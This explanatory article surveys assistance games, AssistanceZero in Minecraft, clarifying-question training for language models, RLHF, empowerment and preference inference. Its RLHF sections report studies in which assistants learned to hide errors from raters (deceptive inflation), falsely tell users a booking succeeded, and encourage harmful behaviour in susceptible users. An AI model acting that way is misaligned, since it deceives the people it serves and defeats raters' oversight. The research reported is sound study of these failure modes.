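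The blueprints come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing. A house can occupy up to 576 positions, and ten block types at 400 positions would give 10^400 structures. The problem is easier than this number suggests because houses have floors, walls and roofs, and most of those structures look nothing like a house. An assistant that sees three corners of a foundation can make a good guess about the fourth. It can also dig out a foundation as soon as the person has marked the outline, but it needs much more specific information to help with decorations.

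### Why the standard method learned to do nothing

The researchers first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that adjusts the network directly towards actions that led to more reward. They tested each assistant in 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated human who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
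|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An action that is right with probability q has an expected reward of 2q − 1, so changing a block increases expected reward only if the assistant is right more than half the time. An untrained network is right far less often. PPO therefore learns early to leave the blocks alone, and an assistant that never builds gets no examples of successful help to learn from.

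The reward is also very noisy. Much of the shared score comes from the human's blocks, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the blueprint is sometimes wrong and loses a point. PPO has to use this one signal to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on its predictions.

The researchers tried 21 variants of PPO. The best one had no memory, received reward only for the assistant's own blocks and got extra credit during training for choosing the right block type. They point out that the changed reward no longer matches the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might benefit from keeping the person from building. Also training the PPO network to predict the blueprint didn't help, and the best version trained this way built 2.8 per cent. Good predictions are probably not enough unless the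 method for choosing actions uses them directly.

### Predicting the goal, then planning

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates the two jobs. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, but in an assistance game the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. Its recurrent network has four outputs:

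- a probability for each action the assistant could take next,
- an estimate V of the total future reward,
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house,
- a probability for each action the human could take next.

The block probabilities compress the belief from 10^400 numbers to 11,000. Because the network gives each position its own probabilities, it can't represent the belief that the walls are either all brick or all wood. This limitation matters less because the reward counts blocks one at a time and the network recalculates every probability after each new action. Once the person places one brick, the predictions for the rest of the wall can all change together.

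To choose an action, the algorithm runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible continuations of the game:

1. Starting from the history so far, h, pick the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions and work out the next state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprint.
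4. Repeat until the search reaches a history it hasn't explored, and use V for everything after that.
5. Update the average value Q of each action along the way, and start again from h.

Here π(a | h) is the network's probability for action a, N(h) is the number of times the search has chosen any action at h, N(h, a) is the number of times it has chosen a there, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have gone well so far, and the second favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried. After 100 simulations, the algorithm favours the actions that the search chose most often.

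Suppose the network gives brick a 60 per cent probability at some position. Placing a brick there is worth about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 immediately, and the search adds its estimate of the value of later moves. The simulated human knows the blueprint, so a block they place is evidence about what belongs there, and the search scores it with the predictions from after the move. The assistant's own block provides no such evidence, so the search can score it with the predictions from before the move, which gives the same average with less noise.

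Training runs 256 games in parallel, plays 64 steps of each, updates the network, and continues. Over 500 rounds, this adds up to about 8.2 million steps. Each update tries to reduce the following loss:

KL(search ‖ π) + 0.01 × (V − actual future reward)² − 3 log p(θ | h) + λ KL(new blueprint prediction ‖ old prediction) − log p(a_H | h).

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term trains the network to pick good actions without searching, and the second trains its estimate of future reward. The terms with log p train it to assign high probability to the true blueprint and to the human's actual next action. The remaining term, whose weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training, keeps the network from forgetting what it has learned about houses in general when it trains on a few new ones.

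The blueprint term, −log p(θ | h), connects this method to the exact ones. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, minimising it alone would give each block the same probability as Bayes' rule applied to the simulated human's behaviour, but real training only approximates this.

Removing the memory reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2 to −0.6 per cent (a negative share means that it did more damage than good). Without the λ term the share was 18.1 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. Switching off the search after training barely changed the share, which was 27.3 per cent instead of 27.0, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain why AssistanceZero beats PPO. According to the listed settings, AssistanceZero did train on more steps than PPO, which had about 4.9 million, but that probably explains little of the gap, since PPO had converged on building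 almost nothing.

### Choosing the simulated human

The researchers compared eight simulated humans. Two were trained to build houses as efficiently as possible, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version was trained with a bonus for randomness, which made it approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with tree search, a method called piKL. The recordings came from only five people, who played 18 games in total. An experienced player was the assistant in half of the games.

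| Simulated human | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Here, cross-entropy is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the actions that people took when building alone. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, piKL assigned a typical human action a probability of about 14 per cent, and the Boltzmann-like model assigned it about one in 200,000. That is a very poor result for the model of human error that most of the theorems use, although a single trained network is only a rough version of it. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and it built too slowly.

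The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL versions produced the best assistants overall, while the PPO and AlphaZero versions produced the worst. They chose piKL for the rest of their work.

However, piKL's search plans as if the other player will do nothing. The simulated human may have picked up some cooperative habits from the recordings, but its planning doesn't account for what the assistant will infer from a block it places. AssistanceZero therefore finds a good response to someone who mostly just builds, rather than searching for a joint policy in which the human deliberately teaches. Malik and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit in their kitchen problem came from such teaching.

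### Compared with imitation, and with real players

Most commercial assistants are first trained by imitation, so the researchers built two assistants that way. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from that network and learned to copy the expert assistant in the recordings. The piKL human needed 245 block changes when building alone, and these assistants reduced that number to 240 and 241. AssistanceZero reduced it to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house.

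The second comparison is slightly unfair to imitation because the expert's behaviour came from only nine games, while AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps. The researchers did try 540 combinations of settings for imitation. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to ask someone whether a single step to the left was better than a step up.

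In the study with real players, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied to balance out learning, and the players didn't know which assistant they had. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer block changes than when building alone (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test).

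Players were most impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. Once, when it had built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks and the assistant removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. It follows from the assistant's belief about the blueprint, since one broken block is strong evidence about the height of the whole wall. But this was a small study of one game, and the expert was still clearly better.

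### Language models with hidden user goals

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for training chatbots. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of the user's task. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Training over whole conversations would give the assistant a reason to ask questions, which it lacks when each reply is rated separately.

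Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar in *CollabLLM*. Their method scores a reply by having a model play a user with an implicit goal for the next few turns, then judging the whole conversation on success, length and engagement. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent.

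In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use a hidden goal that is easier to score. They start from a very detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 of its details, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, a model with 8 billion parameters, may ask as many questions as there are hidden details. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of hidden details that description contains.

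The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the average for that request. This removes some of the noise that made PPO fail in Minecraft, because an attempt isn't rewarded just for having an easy request. Wrong guesses also carry no penalty here, so training gives the assistant no incentive to do nothing.

Training raised the share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. When the assistants couldn't ask anything, the untrained one recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained one 13.6, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking. When it controlled the number of questions, it asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

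Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs. The trained assistant's questions increased the generated image's similarity to the original by an average of 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant's. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, though the questions and answers were longer. These similarity scores are hard to interpret, and a photograph is an unusually stable goal because people can look at it again whenever they are unsure.

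### The simulated user decides what the assistant learns

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the simulated user matters by changing only that between two assistants. One trained with a language model told to play a user, and the other with a model fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. The first assistant's score with its own simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks, they preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the second assistant to the untrained version 58.1 per cent of the time.

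A larger model produced a better assistant when it was trained on real users' messages, but not when it role-played a user. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a real user.

Wu and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues both used role-playing users and got improvements with real people, so role-playing users can be useful. The reward may explain part of the difference. Suh and colleagues relied entirely on ratings by language models, which an assistant can raise in many ways, whereas it is harder for an assistant to get credit for a hidden detail without finding it out.

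Even with a checkable goal, training can go wrong if the simulated user reveals too much. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward each question by how much its answer raises the assistant's log-probability for the true goal, which directly measures learning about θ. They warn that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to a vague question, the assistant can collect this reward without learning to ask anything specific. They therefore train with a simulated user that gives information only in answer to specific, relevant questions.

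Real users also leave things out. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, removed about 40 per cent of the sentences in a simulated user's replies without telling the simulated user. An assistant trained with complete replies then succeeded in 41.2 per cent of customer-service tasks, down from 53.9, and in 74.6 per cent of booking tasks, down from 85.5. Assistants trained with incomplete replies did about equally badly (39.2 and 74.8 per cent). Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate hardly changed.

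A written record did help. Before each action, the assistant notes what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, so a good question can be credited separately from the rest of the conversation. With a smaller model and incomplete replies, this raised success on booking tasks from 72.0 to 76.8 per cent. Bao and colleagues tested it only with simulated users.

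An assistant can also keep an explicit belief without any training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, say existing solvers for assistance games can't handle goals written in ordinary language. Their assistant uses a language model to list a few things the user might want and to weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs a penalty for asking. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for an assistant fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But the weights are a language model's judgments, so Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that they are right, and the assistant looks only one question ahead.

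### What can still be checked

None of the earlier guarantees applies to a trained network. Training tries a tiny fraction of the possible policies and can get stuck on a poor one, as PPO did in Minecraft. No bound exists on how much reward the network loses or how many games it needs. The convergence theorem for Malik and colleagues' Monte Carlo planner doesn't apply because it assumes a correct model of the game. AssistanceZero searches with its own learned predictions, and runs only 20 simulations per move when playing with people.

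Researchers can still measure the shortfall in some cases. They can train a network on a game small enough to solve exactly, such as the two-step kitchen, and compare its score with the known optimum. In larger games, they can compare it with an assistant that knows the goal, as Woodward and colleagues did. No assistant can beat the best fully informed one, so a small gap is good evidence of near-optimal play. A large gap is harder to interpret, because some of the loss may be unavoidable. For conversations, *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) measures regret against a strong reference strategy, but nobody has shown that this strategy is optimal, so zero regret doesn't mean optimal play.

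The predictions are easier to test. Since the researchers have the true blueprint for every house, they can check whether blocks to which the network assigns an 80 per cent probability are in the blueprint 80 per cent of the time. This would show whether the predictions are reliable for the simulated human, and the same check on recordings of real players would show whether they are reliable for people.

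The doctor's threshold game would be a particularly good test of reinforcement learning, though Robertson and colleagues left that approach to future work. With a uniform prior and a doctor who never errs, no method can have an average error below 1/128, or about 0.8 percentage points, after five questions. A network that averaged 1.5 points would therefore have failed to learn the best strategy. The image study trains an assistant for a related task, choosing questions on a limited budget, but no formula gives the best possible score there.

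A harder test would use the lopsided prior on which bisection fails, where half of all doctors' thresholds are below 0.1. The best single question for that prior is at about 0.38 and leaves an average error of 0.094. A network trained on the prior should learn to choose this question. Reinforcement learning would be most useful for doctors whose errors follow no known formula, but there would then be no known optimum to compare its results with. Success on the simple cases would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the method works on the difficult ones.

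## What do methods with a different objective offer?

The developers of the best-known chatbots fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the chatbot to score well on it, rather than solving an assistance game. This takes relatively little computation and requires no list of possible goals, but the chatbot learns to earn good judgments, even from people who can't see what it did. Another approach, empowerment, tries to keep many outcomes within a person's reach without working out what they want. It has done well in small tests, but its main theorem covers only the average over all possible goals.

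### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the same difficulty as the assistance game, which is that nobody can write a formula for what people want from a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the version for language models to four papers published between 2017 and 2022. In outline, it works like this:

1. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
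2. After many such choices, engineers fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any reply a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write replies with higher scores, while keeping it close to the model it started from.

Step 2 usually uses the Boltzmann formula and takes each reply's total reward, G, as its value. If β = 1 and people prefer reply A to reply B 88 per cent of the time, A must be worth 2 more than B. Enough comparisons reveal every such difference, and therefore G itself up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. RLHF therefore has its own guarantee of identifying the optimal policy, given unlimited data, raters who see everything and a correct formula.

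*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as a special case of the assistance problem in which the human's only actions are comparisons, which inform the machine but have no other effect.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), objects to splitting a machine into a part that learns the reward and a part that acts on it. On the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, he illustrated the problem with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three.

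Suppose Alice gets home in an hour and wants the pie an hour after that. Making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another hour. The right pie is worth 1 on time and 0.7 an hour late, and the wrong pie is worth 0.

| Plan | Result | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start now | Right one time in three | 0.33 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | Right, but an hour late | 0.70 |
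| Make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, then fill it | Right and on time | 1.00 |

A robot with separate parts for learning and acting can't form the last plan, because the acting part treats the current reward estimate as final. Shah says that alternating between learning and acting doesn't fix this, since the two parts still plan separately.

A planner that combines the two can also skip questions whose answers it will probably never need. A household robot that had to learn all of θ first might ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, because the answer is part of her preferences. The planner can also learn from ordinary behaviour while there is still time to help. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas a robot that learns from complete demonstrations could help only with her next pie. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential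 Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to a machine that gives advice, which learns about a person's biases as well as their reward while advising them.

None of this helps when all communication comes before any action, because the two designs are then equivalent. The doctor's threshold game is an example, since the program asks its questions and then reports one number.

Shah also distinguishes how engineers train a system from what the system does afterwards. RLHF could produce an assistant that makes the crust and waits, if raters judge whole episodes and prefer those in which it does so. The argument therefore applies mainly to a machine that decides once what people want and then stops learning, and much less to the use of human feedback as training data. It also compares perfect planners, which Shah agrees are intractable to compute.

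### When raters see only part of what happened

The guarantee for RLHF fails if raters don't see everything. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant has installed a driver and can try to install a second package. The rater sees only the log. Installing both is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a failure that shows an error message is worth −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the person would rather know about it, but it produces the same log as stopping after the driver.

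Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees a log with no message about the package considers stopping and a hidden failure equally likely. The rater values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value judging by the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
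| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF learns the values in the last column, so the assistant hides its errors. It would do so for any rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below five in six. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. On average, raters overestimate the assistant's work more than they would under the best policy, so it looks better to them.

Very suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping is the best choice and is still worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, which gives it the highest apparent value of any option. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to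 the rater than silence. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to reduce how much raters underestimate it.

Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation or overjustification must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, provided that the same state always looks the same to the rater. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that RLHF picks looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so its gap is larger. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher than the optimal policy's, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be lower, which is overjustification. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes an unlimited number. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation,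 a popular variant that skips the separate reward model.

The gap would vanish if raters knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but real raters don't. Modeling what raters see and believe is a more practical remedy. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose badly. It led to the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of those three results to luck.

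The failure was the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If raters consider the two equally likely, their choices show only that such successes are worth 11 on average. A reward function that gives 1 to a success with errors left visible and 21 to one with errors suppressed fits all the feedback equally well, so no algorithm can rule it out from the comparisons alone. An assistant that maximised this function would always suppress errors.

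### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model's own users rate it. They had a small language model talk to simulated users, collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle.

In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

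In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2 per cent of them would approve of a reply that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise that 2 per cent from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its replies.

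Mixing safety data into training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model talked users out of their trips instead of lying to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and designed the settings so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. The experiments are good evidence that training will produce harmful replies when they earn good ratings, but they can't show how often real users would rate such replies highly.

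### What an assistance game would change

*AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. This is right in principle in the booking case, because the reward depends on whether the user gets a ticket, and a thumbs up is only evidence about what the user wants. If a user who hears "it's booked" approves 90 per cent of the time, whether they urgently need the ticket or hardly care, then by Bayes' rule the approval doesn't change the machine's belief about what they want. The machine therefore gains no reward by lying, and the lie may make the user miss the trip.

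But the machine can only reason this way if it has a good model of what users see and how they rate. Experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary RLHF model that included the same facts would avoid some of the same mistakes. An assistance game also can't recover information that the feedback doesn't contain. With the ambiguous installation log, the machine would remain uncertain between the two reward functions, and the outcome would depend on its prior. Someone who sincerely approves of bad advice would mislead either kind of machine unless its model of people allowed for that. Emmons and colleagues show that even an optimal assistant can have a reason to interfere with what a person observes.

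Training a chatbot this way is also difficult because, unlike the Minecraft houses, its real users' goals have no blueprint. Engineers would probably have to rely on someone's judgment of whether a conversation went well, and that judgment would again be limited by what the person can see.

### Keeping options open

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens later. *AvE* (2020), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, added it to a robot's ordinary reward, with a coefficient that sets how much it counts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, made it the robot's whole objective, in the form

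𝓔 = average of Σ γᵗ × I(a_H; s⁺ | s), with the sum running over time steps t,

where s is the state at time t, a_H is the person's action then, and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. I is the *mutual information* between them:

I(a_H; s⁺ | s) = average of log [P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s)].

If every door in a corridor is locked, the person's choice of door changes nothing, so the ratio is always 1 and I is zero. If four doors lead to different rooms and the person picks each equally often, the choice raises the probability of one room from 1/4 to 1, so the ratio is 4 and I = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

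Suppose there are five rooms, A to E, and the person can already enter A and B. A robot has time to unlock either C and D together or E alone. If the person would pick equally often among the rooms they can enter, unlocking C and D gives 2 bits of empowerment and unlocking E gives 1.58, so an empowering robot unlocks C and D. That is the right choice if the person is equally likely to want any of the five rooms. But suppose they have been rattling the handle of E, which suggests they want to go in. Unlocking E is the better choice once the probability that they want it passes one third, with the rest shared equally among the other rooms. An assistance-game robot would then switch to E, but an empowering robot would still unlock C and D because it only counts the rooms the person could enter.

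Myers and colleagues calculate empowerment from the person's actual behaviour, so options the person never takes add nothing. Oddly, someone who always goes straight to E has no empowerment by this measure, because their actions are completely predictable.

Their theorem connects empowerment to reward:

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × J,

where e is about 2.718 and J is the reward that the person earns, averaged over all the goals they might have. High empowerment therefore guarantees some minimum average reward, though the most empowering policy needn't be the one with the highest reward. The theorem requires a Boltzmann-rational person, a long enough horizon, an environment in which the person can eventually reach any state, and rewards drawn from a uniform distribution. So the method needs no prior over goals, but the guarantee assumes a very particular one.

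To estimate 𝓔 in larger environments, Myers and colleagues train networks to recognise which later states really followed from a given situation. One estimate uses the person's latest action and another leaves it out. The difference between them approximates the log ratio in the formula, and the robot treats it as a reward for reinforcement learning. They tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people:

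| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred the reward rarely beat one that acted at random, so the result is little evidence of how empowerment would compare with a good assistance-game solver. Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people.

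Empowerment seems most useful early on, when the machine knows little about the goal and the same obstacles block many goals. It can do harm when the person wants to commit to something. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one. They also warn that designers must decide whose power to increase, and that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for reducing someone's power.

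### Finishing only the obvious part

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turned the idea into a method for code completion, which they call Empower. It needs only finished programs to learn from:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each next piece of text was, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose product stays above a threshold.
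4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.40, their running products are 0.95, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictability is linked to empowerment because the influence of a programmer's next word on the finished text can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant may as well write it. But unpredictable text doesn't always give the programmer much influence. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant would still stop there.

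In a test with a simulated programmer and 554 competition problems, one small model trained with Empower led to more than twice as many correct solutions as the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to try two assistants without knowing which was which. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the untrained model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Fourteen people preferred the Empower assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

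It also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. People accepted roughly 17 suggestions each, compared with 21, so they seem to have liked it because it interrupted them less, not because it wrote more of their code. The threshold in this study was also much looser, at about 6 per cent, so the "obvious" suggestions involved a good deal of guesswork. The study didn't include an assistant trained by RLHF or one that asked questions, and all the tasks were competition problems.

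### Why feedback became the standard

RLHF fits easily into the way companies build language models. A rater only has to pick the better of two replies. Williams and colleagues note that user ratings cost the provider nothing and that satisfied users are good for business. Engineers don't have to list possible goals or choose a prior over them, and the only human behaviour they have to model is how people compare replies. The designer of an assistance game has to specify the possible goals, a prior over them, and a model of how people act while the machine is helping them, and then has to solve or approximate a very hard planning problem.

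History probably played a part too. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes a naive plan that researchers discussed before GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which was to infer human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise them. Assistance games were partly an answer to the flaws in that plan, and they describe how the finished machine should reason. Training a large network instead selects whatever internal procedure scores well, which may not include anything like a belief about θ.

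RLHF can still borrow from the assistance approach. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to the reward model and uses it to choose which comparisons to show people, much as the diagnostic program chooses its patients. The paper reports that this greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. The method improves the choice of comparisons during training, but it doesn't by itself make the finished assistant ask its user questions.

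*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tests that last ability regardless of how developers trained the assistant. A simulated user has a particular product in mind, and the assistant has up to 15 turns to find out what the user wants before it ranks 15 candidates. When 50 people took the assistant's place, they ranked the right product first 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Their success rate ranged from 18 per cent for a travel mug to 67 per cent for an antacid and for dog treats. They failed about half the time even though they presumably understood that their job was to find out what the user wanted.

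## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

A machine with a wrong model of how people choose can learn the wrong preferences, and more data may only make it more confident in them. Behaviour alone can't show which choices reflect a preference and which are mistakes, so every method has to assume something about how people err. Some wrong assumptions are harmless, but wrongly assuming that people already know what they like can leave them worse off than no help at all.

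### Preferences and errors can trade places

Imagine two doctors who see the same patients. One wants few missed heart attacks and false alarms, and always makes the decision that serves this aim. The other wants as many as possible but gets every decision backwards:

- A rational doctor with reward R takes the action with the highest R.
- An anti-rational doctor with reward −R takes the action with the lowest −R.

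These are the same action, so the two doctors will treat the same patients. No decision could rule out the second description, even though it sounds absurd.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which converts the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any R is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore R and produce that behaviour regardless. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

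Ordinary IRL is ambiguous too, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes the ambiguity that matters. That doesn't work when the person's rationality is also unknown. The machine has no safe policy either, because for every policy there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward, and they argue that this doesn't help:

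1. One short instruction, "apply p to R", turns any pair into the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One is a person who wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Another is a perfectly rational person whose only desire is to do exactly what they did.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.
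4. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to spell out the person's biases.

To illustrate the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this step but don't prove it. Even without it, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the opposite, because the reversed pair (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs to the true pair and is about as simple.

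### What it takes to tell them apart

The result applies to a machine with no assumptions about how people err, but most machines are built with some. Under the Boltzmann formula, people are more likely to choose better options, which rules out the anti-rational doctor. Inverse decision theory can correct for a doctor who ignores half the chart, if the observer knows which half.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Despite their result, they hope that a few simple ones, plus enough data, will be sufficient to infer what a person wants.

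Another option is to measure people's errors where we already know the preferences. Suppose a hospital gives the doctor practice cases with a stated threshold of 0.10 and the doctor acts as if it were 0.15, while the doctor's decisions about real patients fit a threshold of 0.20. The doctor's own threshold is then 0.15 if the bias always adds 0.05, but about 0.13 if the bias always raises the threshold by half. Practice cases with other stated thresholds would show which correction is right, but we would still have to assume that the doctor errs in the same way when the preferences are their own.

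We could also ask the doctor. What people say is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it in principle, and asking helps only if we assume that people mean roughly what they say. I think few readers would object to that assumption, but even the order of the questions can change people's accounts of their own values.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that an earlier attempt to learn people's errors from data, separately from their rewards, ran into significant practical difficulties. They expect every model of human behaviour to be somewhat wrong, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so it is useful to know how wrong a model can be before the inference fails.

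### Which errors in the model are harmless

The Boltzmann formula can work even when it doesn't describe the person's mistakes accurately. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine using it will learn a reward function with the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow almost any pattern. The proof assumes unlimited data and a machine that considers every possible reward function, so it doesn't fully cover a program that can adjust only a single θ.

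A wrong β does even less harm, because the machine still ranks all policies correctly. If β is 5 and the machine assumes 10, it infers differences in value that are half their real size, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. But the same paper proves that a machine that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to any misspecification.

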